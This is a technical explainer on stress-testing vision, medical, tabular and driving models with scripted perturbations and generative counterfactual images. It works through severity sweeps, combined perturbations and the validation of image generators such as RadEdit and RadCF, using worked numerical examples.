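Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, a benchmark of short sequences in which most images change slightly from one frame to the next. The flip probability is the share of these steps at which the model's answer changes. If a detector finds a pedestrian in the first ten of 31 frames, loses them for the next ten and then finds them again, its answer flips in 2 of 30 steps, or 6.7%. This measure is useful for video because it reveals flickering, but like prediction-preservation, it doesn't penalise a detector that is consistently wrong.

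### Simulating the sensor

ImageNet-C scripts alter a finished picture. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the software company Kitware, can instead calculate how a camera with a given focal length, aperture and pixel size would record a scene.

Noise shows why this matters. A camera pixel turns light into electrons, and because light arrives in separate particles, a pixel that collects *N* electrons on average will vary by about √*N*. The electronics then add read noise of *r* electrons, so

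total noise = √(*N* + *r*²).

NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* uses a read noise of 25 electrons in a code example. At that setting, a bright pixel with 10,000 electrons has a noise of 103 electrons, about 1% of its signal, while a dark pixel with 100 electrons has a noise of 27 electrons, or 27%. A script that adds the same percentage of noise to every pixel would therefore add too little to a pedestrian in shadow or too much to one in sunlight.

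Physical units let a tester take severity levels from a camera's data sheet and compare sensors before buying them, but they don't guarantee realistic values. The module's example of "light" read noise uses 500,000 electrons, five times what a pixel can hold at the default setting. Some parts of the toolkit also simplify the physics. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* reduces contrast using a distance map and an estimated sky colour, and unless the tester supplies a map, it treats the whole scene as equally far away.

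In NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026), Kitware calls the perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them for certification or as the only validation of a model. As of February 2026, it was still comparing them with real degraded images. Sensor simulation is most useful when the condition comes from the camera, such as a cheaper lens or longer exposure, while the distance map matters more for fog on a road.

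### Running a severity sweep

A severity sweep runs the same model on the same inputs at a series of severity levels. RichardWebster and Veenhuis (2026) demonstrate one with NRTK on a drone photograph in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*. Their detector found 23 objects in the original image, and they treated these detections as the correct answers. They first ran the haze script at zero strength to confirm that the score was a perfect 1.0, a check for errors in the test program. They then ran it at 30 levels, from 0 to 2.7.

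The score fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at about 2.5. Small objects disappeared first, many of them by a level of 1.0. RichardWebster and Veenhuis say objects near the bottom of the picture lasted longest because the haze was densest at the horizon. But the code they show includes no distance map, so the haze is uniform, and those objects may have lasted because they were larger. The sweep also measures only whether the detections stay the same, since nobody checked whether the original 23 were correct.

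If the script follows the fog formula, the level equals *β* × *d*, and the tester can convert it to a visibility in metres. For a pedestrian 20 metres away, a level of 2.5 corresponds to a visibility of 24 metres, and a level of 1.0 to 60 metres.

For the pedestrian detector, the tester can avoid this conversion by setting the visibility directly. The table shows an invented sweep on 1,000 clear images, each with one pedestrian within 20 metres. The pedestrians are 800 adults and 200 children.

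| Visibility | Missed | Found when clear, now missed | Missed when clear, now found | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 20 | – | – | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 200 m | 22 | 4 | 2 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 120 m | 27 | 10 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| 80 m | 40 | 24 | 4 | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| 50 m | 120 | 103 | 3 | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 30 m | 430 | 411 | 1 | 40.0% | 55.0% |

The overall miss rate exceeds the 5% limit at a visibility between 80 and 50 metres. The curve bends sharply there, so a straight line between the two points would be unreliable, and the tester should also test at 70 and 60 metres. The miss rate for children already exceeds the limit at 80 metres, where the detector misses one child in 14, but a tester who looked only at the overall rate would pass the detector at that visibility.

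This is a contrastive test, so the added fog must have caused the extra misses. The images of the 24 pedestrians newly missed at 80 metres are the best ones to inspect, since they show where the detector starts to fail. If thin fog made the detector miss many pedestrians it had previously found and find many it had previously missed, the detector would be unstable even though the total number of misses hardly changed.

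Small details can spoil the pairing of clear and perturbed images. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that ImageNet-C stores its images with light JPEG compression, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. The tester should compress the clear copies in the same way. If a script has random parts, such as the position of raindrops on the lens, the tester should keep them the same at every level, then repeat the sweep with different ones. RichardWebster and Veenhuis found a much noisier curve for droplets than for haze, because the result depends on where the drops land.

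*NCGR* (2026) measures this effect for a detector that uses several car cameras. A script turned the cameras by up to 15 degrees and shifted them by up to 10 centimetres, and the researchers ran each test with four random seeds. The standard deviation of the detection score was 0.0035 for "static" shifts, where the score was about 0.33, and 0.0011 for "dynamic" shifts, where it was about 0.40. A difference of 0.005 between two models in the static test could therefore be due to the seed.

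Summarising a sweep in one number can hide the conditions in which a model does badly. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) divides a detector's average score over all disturbances and severity levels by its score on clean data. In the invented sweep, the detector finds 87.2% of pedestrians on average over the five fog levels and 98% in clear air, which gives a ratio of 0.89, even though it misses 43% of pedestrians at 30 metres. The ratio would also rise if the tester added more levels of thin fog.

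*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that camera perturbations often caused abrupt changes in steering even when the average error was small, so an average over images can hide a danger when the model controls a vehicle. Perturbing LiDAR, which measures distance with lasers, usually degraded performance more gradually. Tests on recorded images can't show how a steering error changes the next image the camera captures, so they should come before tests in a moving vehicle, not replace them.

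### A procedure for medical images

Islam and colleagues describe a sweep of five medical-image perturbations, which others can reproduce with freely available software. Brightness scales every pixel value, while contrast moves the values towards or away from the image's average. Gamma correction raises each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a chosen power. For example, a power of 2 turns 0.5 into 0.25 but leaves pure black and pure white unchanged. Sharpness strengthens or weakens the difference between a pixel and its surroundings, and Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The sweep can increase or decrease the first four, but it can only increase blur.

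The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose perturbations that correspond to how staff take the images.
2. Apply each at six levels, which gives 30 altered copies of the test set.
3. Keep the model and its decision threshold fixed throughout.
4. Measure the AUC, the share of sick patients the model detects and the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags.
5. Calculate these separately for each disease and patient group.
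6. Repeat the test on images from another source.

The main test set had 38,240 chest X-rays, so testing 30 copies of each requires about 1.15 million model runs per network. The researchers tested four networks and repeated the study on skin photographs from five sites.

In most cases the AUC hardly changed, while the detection and false-alarm rates shifted considerably. This can happen because the AUC depends only on the order of the patients' scores. Suppose a model detects 80 of 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 90 of 900 healthy ones. If brighter images then raise every patient's score without changing the order, the model might detect 92 sick patients but flag 225 healthy ones at the same threshold. The third step is essential because the AUC would be identical, and a tester who reported only that would miss the 135 additional false alarms.

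The effects were larger for some diseases than others and differed between patient groups. Transformer networks gave more stable results than older convolutional ones, but one transformer lost much of this advantage when Islam and colleagues trained it without pretraining on ImageNet. The results therefore don't show that the design alone makes a network robust.

The procedure's weak point is its choice of levels, because a brightness change of "+2" has no fixed relation to the exposure on an X-ray machine. A hospital could instead measure how much brightness and sharpness vary among its own scanners and set the levels to match.

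### Numbers in a table

A credit or demand model takes a row of numbers instead of an image. Changing each number independently can produce rows that make no sense, such as a cold day with midsummer humidity. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, avoid this by drawing the noise for all columns together, with the same correlations as the real data. The change to column *j* is

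change = *ε*ⱼ × *b* × *σ*ⱼ,

where *σ*ⱼ is the column's standard deviation and *b* is the budget, or severity. The values *ε*ⱼ follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and the correlations of the data. Suppose income has a standard deviation of $20,000, monthly card spending has one of $500, and their correlation is 0.8. With a budget of 10%, a row whose income rises by $2,000 will see its spending rise by $40 on average, give or take $30.

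One way to measure stability is to perturb each row several times, take the root mean square of the changes in the prediction, and average this over all rows. If a predicted default risk of 10% becomes 11%, 9%, 12% and 10% in four trials, the score for that row is about 1.2 percentage points. The score has no upper limit, so it is best used to compare models. The comparison can mislead, because a model that ignored every input would get the best possible score, zero.

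The script rounds perturbed values in whole-number columns. For the number of children in a household, with a standard deviation of 1, rounding would almost always undo a change made within a 10% budget, so the tester has to raise the budget. Categories such as season are harder to perturb, because changing winter to summer also requires changing the temperature. Prakash R and colleagues generally advise against perturbing categories and, where it is necessary, allow only combinations that occur in the training data. They also offer a version of the method that adds less noise where rows are dense and more where they are sparse.

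Small budgets test whether a model is steady near familiar rows, but they don't imitate extreme conditions. With a budget of 2%, nearly all changes stay within 6% of a standard deviation, whereas a recession might raise unemployment by three standard deviations. The tester can shift the columns that far, but the correlations measured in normal years may not hold in a crisis. In that case, a structured scenario of the kind Zhao and colleagues recommend for time series is the better choice.

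### Models that take images and text

When a model reads both a question and an image, a script can remove or exchange either. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this with medical multiple-choice questions from two journals, NEJM and JAMA. They ran five scored tests:

- The first removes the image from every question.
- The second removes it from 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without it. Guessing would score 20%.
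- The third shuffles the answer options of those 175 questions.
- The fourth replaces one to four of the wrong options with irrelevant ones.
- The fifth exchanges the image in 40 questions for one that makes a different option correct.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The middle three columns are without images.

| Model | NEJM, image removed | JAMA, image removed | 175 questions | Options shuffled | Four options replaced | Image exchanged |
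|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81 → 68 | 87 → 83 | 38 | 32 | 20 | 83 → 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 → 65 | 85 → 75 | 37 | 33 | 17 | 81 → 48 |
| o3 | 81 → 67 | 85 → 83 | 38 | 31 | 20 | 77 → 53 |
| o4-mini | 76 → 66 | 80 → 78 | 34 | 34 | 17 | 72 → 38 |
| GPT-4o | 67 → 37 | 70 → 69 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 37 → 42 |

The second and fourth tests give the clearest evidence. Without the image, GPT-5 answered 38% of the 175 questions correctly, nearly twice the guessing rate. When the original wrong options were replaced with four irrelevant ones, its accuracy fell to 20%. Its success therefore depended on the original set of options, perhaps because it had seen the published questions in training. GPT-4o scored only 3% because it usually declined to answer. Declining would be the right response in a clinic where a scan had failed to load, but a plain accuracy score counts it as wrong.

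We learn less from shuffling the answer options. Shuffling lowered GPT-5's score by ten questions out of 175 when it could not see the images, but raised it by eight questions when it could. Gu and colleagues suggest the rise may be due to chance, and the drop is only slightly larger, so it may be too.

The fifth test differs from an ordinary perturbation because the correct answer changes. Gu and colleagues see the falls of 24 to 34 points in the first four models as a sign that these models had learned to pair images with answers instead of interpreting them. But a model that ignored the new images would repeat its old answers. GPT-5's old answers were right 83% of the time, so repeating them would have scored at most 17%. It scored 52%, so it must have changed many answers correctly. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder.

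The robustness score averages 1 minus a "fragility" value across the five tests. For the first test, fragility is the average loss of accuracy when the image is removed, which is 0.075 for GPT-5. This penalises a model for using the image, even when the question can't be answered without it. The separate results are more useful than the average. All the results are for models from 2024 and 2025, so a clinic should rerun the tests on the model it plans to use.

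### Why combined perturbations are hard to predict

Fog often comes with darkness, and a camera on a moving car adds blur. The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. With three perturbations at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 tests. One of these uses no perturbation, 15 use one, 75 use two and 125 use all three.

If the perturbations acted independently, single tests would be enough. Arif and colleagues give an example in which a model classifies 90% of images correctly under one perturbation, 80% under a second and 70% under a third. With independent perturbations, the model would classify 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of images correctly under all three together, or 504 out of 1,000.

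Suppose instead that the same difficult images tend to fail each time, so that the 100 failures under the first perturbation are among the 200 under the second, which are among the 300 under the third. Then 700 images survive the combination. If no image fails under more than one perturbation, only 400 survive. Both figures assume that an image that survives each perturbation alone also survives them together.

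That assumption fails when perturbations interact. In the fog example, the dark coat differed from the wall by 60 in clear air and by 39 in fog. Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian only if this difference is at least three times the noise. It succeeds in clear air with a noise of 15, where the ratio is 60 / 15, or 4, and in fog with a noise of 2, where the ratio is 39 / 2, or 19.5. In fog with a noise of 15, the ratio is 39 / 15, or 2.6, and the detector misses the pedestrian. Interactions like this can push the result far below 400. Perturbations can also cancel out, as when a brighter exposure makes up for a dark street, and then more than 700 may survive.

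The product is also inaccurate when a model makes mistakes on clean images, because it counts those mistakes once for each perturbation. One detector that Arif and colleagues tested on driving scenes has a clean accuracy of 82.2%. Three harmless perturbations would each score 0.822, but their product would be 0.56. Dividing each score by the clean accuracy before multiplying, then multiplying the result by the clean accuracy once, removes this error.

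The order of the scripts also matters. Fog lies between the scene and the camera, and the sensor adds noise afterwards. If the tester adds the noise first, the fog script reduces it from 15 to about 4.5 while fading the coat, and the detector appears to pass. Scripts should run in the order the effects occur, from the air to the lens, the sensor and finally the compression. Even then, NRTK warns that applying effects one after another may not fully reproduce effects that occur together.

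### Predicting combinations from single and paired tests

Arif and colleagues check whether perturbations act independently by comparing the measured score for each pair with the product of the two single scores. They square each difference, divide it by the variance expected from chance, and add up the results in a chi-squared test. For a predicted score of 0.72 and a measured one of 0.69 on 1,000 images, the contribution is 0.03² / (0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or about 4.5, compared with about 1 from chance alone. With 10,000 images, a difference of one percentage point would contribute slightly more than that, so the test can reject independence over a gap that hardly matters when the test set is large.

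When perturbations don't affect accuracy independently, the program TestifAI runs the 91 tests with no more than two perturbations and records whether the model got each image right. It then trains a random forest on these results to predict the share of correct answers in the other 125 tests. The forest is a set of 100 decision trees that each split the tests by severity level.

They checked the predictions by running all the tests on four image tasks and one language task. They report an error below 7% for aggregate scores, which average over many combinations. More than 90% of the predictions for single tests were within 0.1 of the true value. However, that figure includes the 91 tests used for training, so as many as one in six of the unseen tests may have been further off. The largest error for a whole region was 0.109, where all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, the conditions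 that matter most in a stress test.

With 10,000 images, running all 216 tests takes 2.16 million model runs, while running 91 takes 910,000, or 58% fewer. TestifAI also stops a test early once the score settles, which brought the total reduction to between 62% and 83% on the image tasks but made no difference on the language task. Arif and colleagues summarise the reduction as 60–80%. It grows with the number of perturbations: four give 1,296 combinations, of which only 171 use two perturbations or fewer.

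The method can't predict a failure under three perturbations if tests of pairs show no sign of it. Suppose fog, blur and darkness each use up 40% of the detector's margin for error. Any two use 80%, so every single and paired test passes, but all three together use 120% and the detector fails. A random forest is also limited because its predictions are averages of the results it was trained on. If the lowest score among all the pairs is 0.56, it can't predict a lower score, such as 0.504, for three perturbations at full strength.

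A few real tests with three perturbations reduce this risk, and Arif and colleagues found that adding some of these tests improved the predictions. For the pedestrian detector, the tester should always run the harshest plausible combination directly. If 91 tests are too many, a well-chosen set of 36 can cover every pair of levels among three perturbations. This older approach, called combinatorial interaction testing, is designed to find failures but doesn't estimate scores for the combinations it leaves out.

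TestifAI also leaves the user to decide which combinations of perturbations can occur. To help, it can predict how much the altered images differ from the originals. Arif and colleagues found that images with the same score could be either recognisable or unrecognisable, so a person still has to look at them.

### Arbitrary severity, familiar scripts and missing ones

A tester can make almost any model pass or fail by choosing the perturbation levels. Levels tied to a measured quantity, such as visibility in metres or a sensor's known error, are harder to manipulate. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) altered LiDAR measurements by only one to two centimetres, although the sensor's error can reach ten, and detectors found up to 23.5% fewer obstacles. This result is more worrying than a failure at an arbitrary "level 5", because the sensor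 may produce larger errors in ordinary use.

As Stammel and colleagues argue, a test can also be too easy if the developer made similar changes to the training images, which is called augmentation. *AtmosphericFog*, a ready-made augmentation script in Albumentations, uses the same fog formula. It estimates distance from position in the picture, and its default settings let through 5% to 37% of the light at a distance of 1 on its scale. Training a detector with it therefore exposes the detector to fog much like the tester's. Islam and colleagues found that training with altered brightness, contrast and gamma helped one convolutional network mainly against those same perturbations. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark and ask researchers who do so to state it clearly.

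Augmentation may still help the model. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that training on perturbed data improved robustness to real glare, raindrops and blocked views. Testers need to keep at least one script out of training. If the detector misses 4% of pedestrians at 50 metres with the fog script it was trained on and 12% with an unfamiliar one, 12% is the safer figure to report.

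Some conditions can't be scripted because nobody can write down everything that changes. Real fog also wets the road, makes drivers switch on their lights and leads people to pull up their hoods. A new hospital scanner may alter the noise, the sharpness and the manufacturer's image processing, which may be secret, all at once. If the tester has some images from the new scanner, a learned image model may be able to reproduce their appearance without a formula.

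## Generating missing conditions with learned image models

A generator is a network trained on many images to reproduce how a condition changes their appearance. A tester supplies a real image and names a change, such as a different scanner. The generator returns a counterfactual image, a version of the original in which only that attribute should differ. Unlike a script, the generator has no written rule for the tester to inspect. Because the test reuses the original image's label, the tester must check that the generator altered nothing else that matters.

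### Editing one region with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, a program adds random noise to images in many small steps, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy image and a text description. To create an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts the network's estimate until a picture that fits the text remains.

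*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of stress testing with this method. Its diffusion model, trained on 487,680 chest X-rays, was used to add or remove signs of disease. The main difficulty was that diseases and their treatments tend to appear together. In one collection, only 1% of the images show a chest drain without a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), so a model told to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain too. But testers need images with a drain and no pneumothorax to check for the reliance on drains described earlier.

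RadEdit gets around this with two outlines, or masks. The edit mask marks what must change and the keep mask marks what must not. The program then works as follows:

1. It adds noise to the original in steps and stores each noisy version, along with the corrections that lead back to the original.
2. It removes the noise step by step. At each step the network makes two estimates of the noise, *p* with the prompt (a radiologist's phrase for a normal X-ray) and *u* without it.
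3. Inside the edit mask, the program uses *u* + 15 × (*p* − *u*). Elsewhere it uses *u*.
4. Inside the keep mask, it overwrites the result with the stored version of the original.

If the two estimates for a point are 0.20 and 0.22, the program uses 0.50. This exaggeration helps remove the disease completely. Areas in neither mask can still change a little, which prevents a visible seam around the edit.

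Pérez-García and colleagues used the method to test classifiers for COVID-19 and pneumothorax. In the COVID-19 data, all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another, so a classifier could score well by recognising each source's markings. They edited the signs of disease out of positive images and left the markings, which gave 2,774 usable images. For pneumothorax, they edited out the collapsed lung and kept the chest drain, which gave 628 images. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain but no collapsed lung. They ran each test on a classifier trained on the biased data and on a more robust one trained to avoid the bias.

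| Accuracy | Biased classifier, ordinary test | Biased classifier, edited images | Sturdier classifier, ordinary test | Sturdier classifier, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 99.1% | 5.5% | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 93.3% | 17.9% | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The more robust classifier serves as a control, because it should have failed too if the edits had left obvious traces of disease. This control can't rule out damage that only the biased classifier reacts to, but a fall from 99.1% to 5.5% is far too large for a few bad edits to explain. Accuracy on the edited images is not quite comparable with accuracy on ordinary ones, since all the edited images are negative and a classifier that never reported disease would score 100% on them. A tester should instead compare the false-alarm rates on the two sets of images.

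A third test added disease or devices to healthy X-rays and had two models outline the lungs. Adding a pacemaker lowered the first model's overlap with the correct outline from 97.4% to 85.0%. The second model, trained on more varied patients, fell from 95.5% to 87.3%. The test depends on the edit leaving the edge of the lung in place. When Pérez-García and colleagues added fluid to the lungs with RadEdit, the second model's overlap fell by 1.6 points. With an older editor that uses no masks, it fell by more than 15 points. Almost all of that larger drop came from the editing, so a tester with only the older editor would have wrongly reported a serious weakness in the model.

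Masks work for changes that stay within a fixed region of the image. They don't help with an enlarged heart, which pushes the edge of the lung aside and makes the stored outline wrong, or with a change of scanner, which affects every pixel.

### Changing an attribute with a causal model

A causal generative model treats an image as the product of known attributes, such as the scanner, and hidden variables for everything else, including the patient's anatomy. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) describe the standard three steps in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. The model infers the hidden variables from the image and its known attributes (abduction), replaces one attribute (action), and decodes the image again with the same hidden variables (prediction).

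A toy version has one hidden variable per pixel, the density *h* of the tissue. Suppose scanner A records a brightness of 90 + 50 × *h*, and scanner B records 60 + 80 × *h*. A lung pixel has a brightness of 115 on scanner A, so *h* is 0.5, and scanner B would have recorded 60 + 80 × 0.5 = 100. A rib pixel has a brightness of 165 on A, so *h* is 1.5, which gives 180 on B. The rib is now 80 units brighter than the lung instead of 50, but the patient is the same. In a real model, networks learn the two rules from images, and the hidden variables describe shapes and textures as well as single pixels.

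Hardly any patient has been X-rayed on both machines at the same moment, so there is usually no correct answer to compare with. Xing and colleagues therefore use three indirect checks:

- Composition: if the tester "changes" the scanner to the one already used, the image should come back unaltered.
- Reversibility: changing from A to B and back to A should restore the original.
- Effectiveness: separate classifiers should recognise the new attribute, and should still give the old answers for everything else.

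The last check can expose a serious fault. Xing and colleagues used several generators to change the direction of the beam in chest X-rays. One was a hierarchical variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into several layers of hidden variables and rebuilds it from them. It produced the requested view in 97.6% of images, but a classifier recognised the patient's original sex in only 73.4% of them. With the researchers' own generator, RadCF, the figure was 94.8%. The classifier can therefore recognise sex in generated images, so most of the difference must come from features that the autoencoder altered by mistake. The scores for fluid around the lungs were between 71% and 76% with every generator, so the classifier itself may be at fault there.

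### A test against real scanners

Stammel and colleagues used a hierarchical autoencoder of the same general type to test whether counterfactual images predict how classifiers behave on real images from another scanner. Their chest X-rays came from PadChest, which has over 160,000 images, and their mammograms from EMBED, which has over 290,000. The X-ray classifiers had to detect pneumonia, and the mammogram classifiers had to sort breasts into four density categories.

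The classifiers used three architectures, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, each trained with three random seeds. Nine X-ray classifiers were trained on images from Philips scanners and tested on images from scanners made by IDC, and nine more were trained and tested the other way round. Other experiments changed the patient's recorded sex, or both sex and scanner. Nine mammogram classifiers were trained on images from one scanner model and tested on images from three others.

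A raw comparison between scanners would confuse the effects of the scanner with differences between patients. Stammel and colleagues therefore sampled real images from the new scanner so that the shares of age groups and pneumonia cases matched the original test set. For mammograms, they matched breast density. Each counterfactual set matched its real counterpart in size and mix of labels. As a baseline, they applied five scripted perturbations, such as higher contrast and blur, each at one fixed strength.

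The score for X-rays was the average precision (from 0 to 1) of the classifier's ranking of patients, and the score for mammograms was AUC. The researchers compared the predicted change in score with the real change. The table shows the correlation *r*, the rank agreement *τ* (explained below) and how often the predicted direction was right.

| Shift | Results | Counterfactual *r* | Best scripted *r* | Counterfactual *τ* | Best scripted *τ* | Counterfactual direction right |
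|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 18 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 18 | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 36 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Mammogram scanner | 27 | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

On the X-rays, scores fell when classifiers moved to Philips images and rose when they moved to IDC images, and the counterfactual test predicted both changes. The scripted perturbations could hardly have predicted both, because they alter images in the same way regardless of the new scanner. They were also a fairly weak baseline, since Stammel and colleagues used a single strength for each and acknowledge that their baselines are not exhaustive. Matching contrast and sharpness to measurements from the new scanner might give more accurate predictions.

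A test that always predicted half of the real drop would have a perfect correlation, so the average error in the predicted change is a better measure of whether a test gets the size of the drop right. On Philips images, this error was 0.017 for the counterfactual test and 0.041 for the best scripted test. On IDC images, blur did slightly better than the counterfactual test, with an error of 0.031 compared with 0.032.

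For the mammograms, the counterfactual test underestimated the drop in scores, most of all on the Senograph 2000D scanner, where its average error was 0.031. Gamma correction had a similar error there, 0.033, although the scripted perturbations as a group suggested almost no change. On the Clearview scanner, the counterfactual test had an error of only 0.003, while the scripted perturbations had errors of at least 0.013. A hospital could therefore treat a predicted drop as a warning that scores will fall, but not as an estimate of how far.

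### High correlation with weak rank agreement

The X-ray scanner result combines a correlation of 0.93 with a rank agreement of 0.49. Rank agreement, in this case Kendall's *τ*, looks at every pair of results and asks whether the prediction puts them in the right order:

*τ* = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A small invented example has two classifiers tested on Philips images and two on IDC images. The numbers are changes in score, in points.

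| | Philips, first | Philips, second | IDC, first | IDC, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | −5 | −7 | +6 | +4 |
| Real | −7 | −5 | +4 | +6 |

The correlation is 0.94, mainly because the gap between the two scanners is large. Of the six pairs, the four that compare a Philips result with an IDC result are in the right order, and the two that compare results from the same scanner are reversed, so *τ* is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.

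The real data follow the same pattern. Eighteen results form 153 pairs, and a *τ* of 0.49 means that the prediction ordered about 114 correctly and 39 incorrectly. Of these pairs, 81 compare the two scanner directions. If the prediction ordered all 81 correctly, as it would if every result had the right sign, it ordered only 33 of the other 72 correctly, slightly fewer than the 36 expected by chance. The hospital could use the test to predict that a move to Philips scanners would hurt performance, but not to identify which of its nine classifiers would be least affected.

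Some of this may be due to the real scores rather than the generator. The matched Philips set has only 121 pneumonia cases, so small differences between classifiers could be chance, which no test can predict. The results for recorded sex are also better in this respect. With a *τ* of 0.70, the agreement within each direction must have been at least 0.36, even if the prediction ordered every pair across directions correctly.

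The 18 results are also not independent, because the nine classifiers in each direction share the same training images, test images and generator. If the generator exaggerates the contrast of Philips images, all nine predictions shift together. The X-ray data therefore provide only two cases, a move to Philips and a move to IDC, for testing whether counterfactual images predict the effect of a new scanner. A method that guessed the direction of each effect at random would get both right one time in four. The mammograms add three more scanners, but the same nine classifiers were tested on all three. For this reason, Stammel and colleagues report the correlations without significance tests.

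### What the generator must have seen

Stammel and colleagues trained the classifiers without images from the scanners that stood in for an unfamiliar machine. However, they trained one generator per collection on images from every scanner in the experiment, including those. They kept the evaluation patients and the diagnoses out of the generators' training. The results therefore support using a generator when a hospital has images from a scanner but lacks labels for them. They provide no evidence about scanners whose images are missing from the generator's training data.

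A generator can still save a lot of labelling work. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 unlabelled X-rays from a new machine and 2% of the patients have pneumonia. To find about 100 cases for an ordinary test, a radiologist would have to read all 5,000 images. The hospital could instead train a generator on the unlabelled images and use it to make labelled X-rays from the old machine look like they came from the new one. Having the radiologist label a few hundred of the new images would still be a wise check on the conversion.

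Xing and colleagues reduce the number of images needed by starting from a generator trained on a large collection and adapting a small set of additional weights to the new hospital's data, which they call specialisation. In one setting, the adapted generator could change the recorded sex convincingly with only 10% of the new collection's training data. Specialisation can also add an attribute that the original generator lacked, such as the presence of a medical device, but it needs examples of that attribute. Neither method can reproduce the effects of a scanner that arrives next month, because the generator has no learned value for that scanner.

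Extreme conditions can also fall outside a generator's training data. If a generator was trained only on fog with at least 80 metres of visibility, fog with 30 metres of visibility is outside its training data, just as it is for the pedestrian detector. Scripted fog is the better choice for 30-metre visibility by day because its physical formula still holds there, even though it lacks wet roads and headlights.

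### Altered labels, artefacts and wrong assumptions

A generator can make a label wrong by removing or adding a pedestrian. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RealWeather* that changing the lanes or vehicles in a driving video would invalidate its labels. Their generator turns clear scenes into bad-weather scenes and back, and they trained it with a reward for keeping lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in place. They found that comparing a program's outlines of these objects before and after the edit, by measuring how much they overlap, is unreliable between clear and bad weather, because fog or snow can hide an object that is still there. They therefore calculated the reward only on videos whose weather stayed the same.

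If a pedestrian's outline disappears in generated fog, a tester may not know whether the fog hid the person or the generator deleted them. Thickening the fog in stages helps, since a pedestrian 10 metres away who vanishes in thin fog has almost certainly been deleted. Someone should also look at every image in which the detector fails only after the fog is added. With 1,000 images and a miss rate of 14%, that means looking at about 140 images.

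Automatic filters can remove only the worst edits. Pérez-García and colleagues compared the change in each image's embedding with the change in its description's embedding, and discarded images where the cosine similarity between the two changes was below 0.2. They warn that the embedder may itself be biased, and that the filter doesn't detect the artefacts left by older editing methods.

Artefacts are traces of the generator, such as slightly blurred edges, that can affect a model even when the label is right. The best check is to regenerate the images without editing the scene and run the model on them too. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) applies this check to a planner, the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path. The planner did noticeably worse on scenes with edited traffic than on regenerated scenes without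 edits, so poor video quality alone does not explain the drop.

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in the original clear images, 50 in regenerated clear images and 140 in generated fog. The generator accounts for 30 of the extra misses and the fog for about 90. Comparing the foggy images only with the originals would attribute all 120 to the fog. Even 90 may be too high, because reproducing a clear image is easier for the generator than adding fog to it. A stricter control is to convert the images to fog and back to clear weather before running the detector.

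Wrong causal assumptions are harder to detect from a single image. Stammel and colleagues assumed that scanner and sex each affect the image and are otherwise unrelated, and they did not give the generator the diagnoses. But in their test data, pneumonia was about three times as common among Philips images (437 of 7,156) as among IDC images (216 of 10,837). A generator trained on such data could learn faint signs of pneumonia as part of how Philips images look and add them to images of healthy patients. If this happened to 1% of the healthy patients in the matched Philips set, it would create about 61 false cases alongside the 121 real ones, and a classifier that detected the added signs would be marked wrong.

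Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, and the close match with real Philips images counts against a large effect. A tester can check by mixing real and generated images and asking radiologists to look for pneumonia without telling them which is which. If they find more pneumonia after the conversion, the generator has added signs of disease as well as changing the apparent scanner. Stammel and colleagues name radiologist evaluation as future work. They also caution that changing the recorded sex may alter other features that correlate with it in the data, such as how staff took the image.

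### Generated weather and rare scenes in driving

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker, describes a generator that produces the camera video for a simulated drive. The generator starts from one real image, a text prompt that sets the weather and light, and a map that marks lanes and shows other road users as boxes. The driving model under test picks a path, the simulator moves the car, and the generator draws the next frames, so a steering error changes the frames the model receives next.

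NVIDIA trained the generator on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries. Its developers searched for clips with rare weather and gave them extra weight, so rain, snow and fog are rare in its training data but not absent. For odd objects such as unusual animals, the developers trained a separate version that can keep an object in the video even when the map has no box for it.

NVIDIA ran existing detectors on the generated videos to check whether the scenes still match their maps. The final version scored 0.83 out of 1 for lanes and 0.40 for vehicles. These scores compare versions of the generator, but without the same detectors' scores on the real recordings, a tester can't tell how many of the errors came from the generator. NVIDIA shows only pictures for edited weather and inserted objects.

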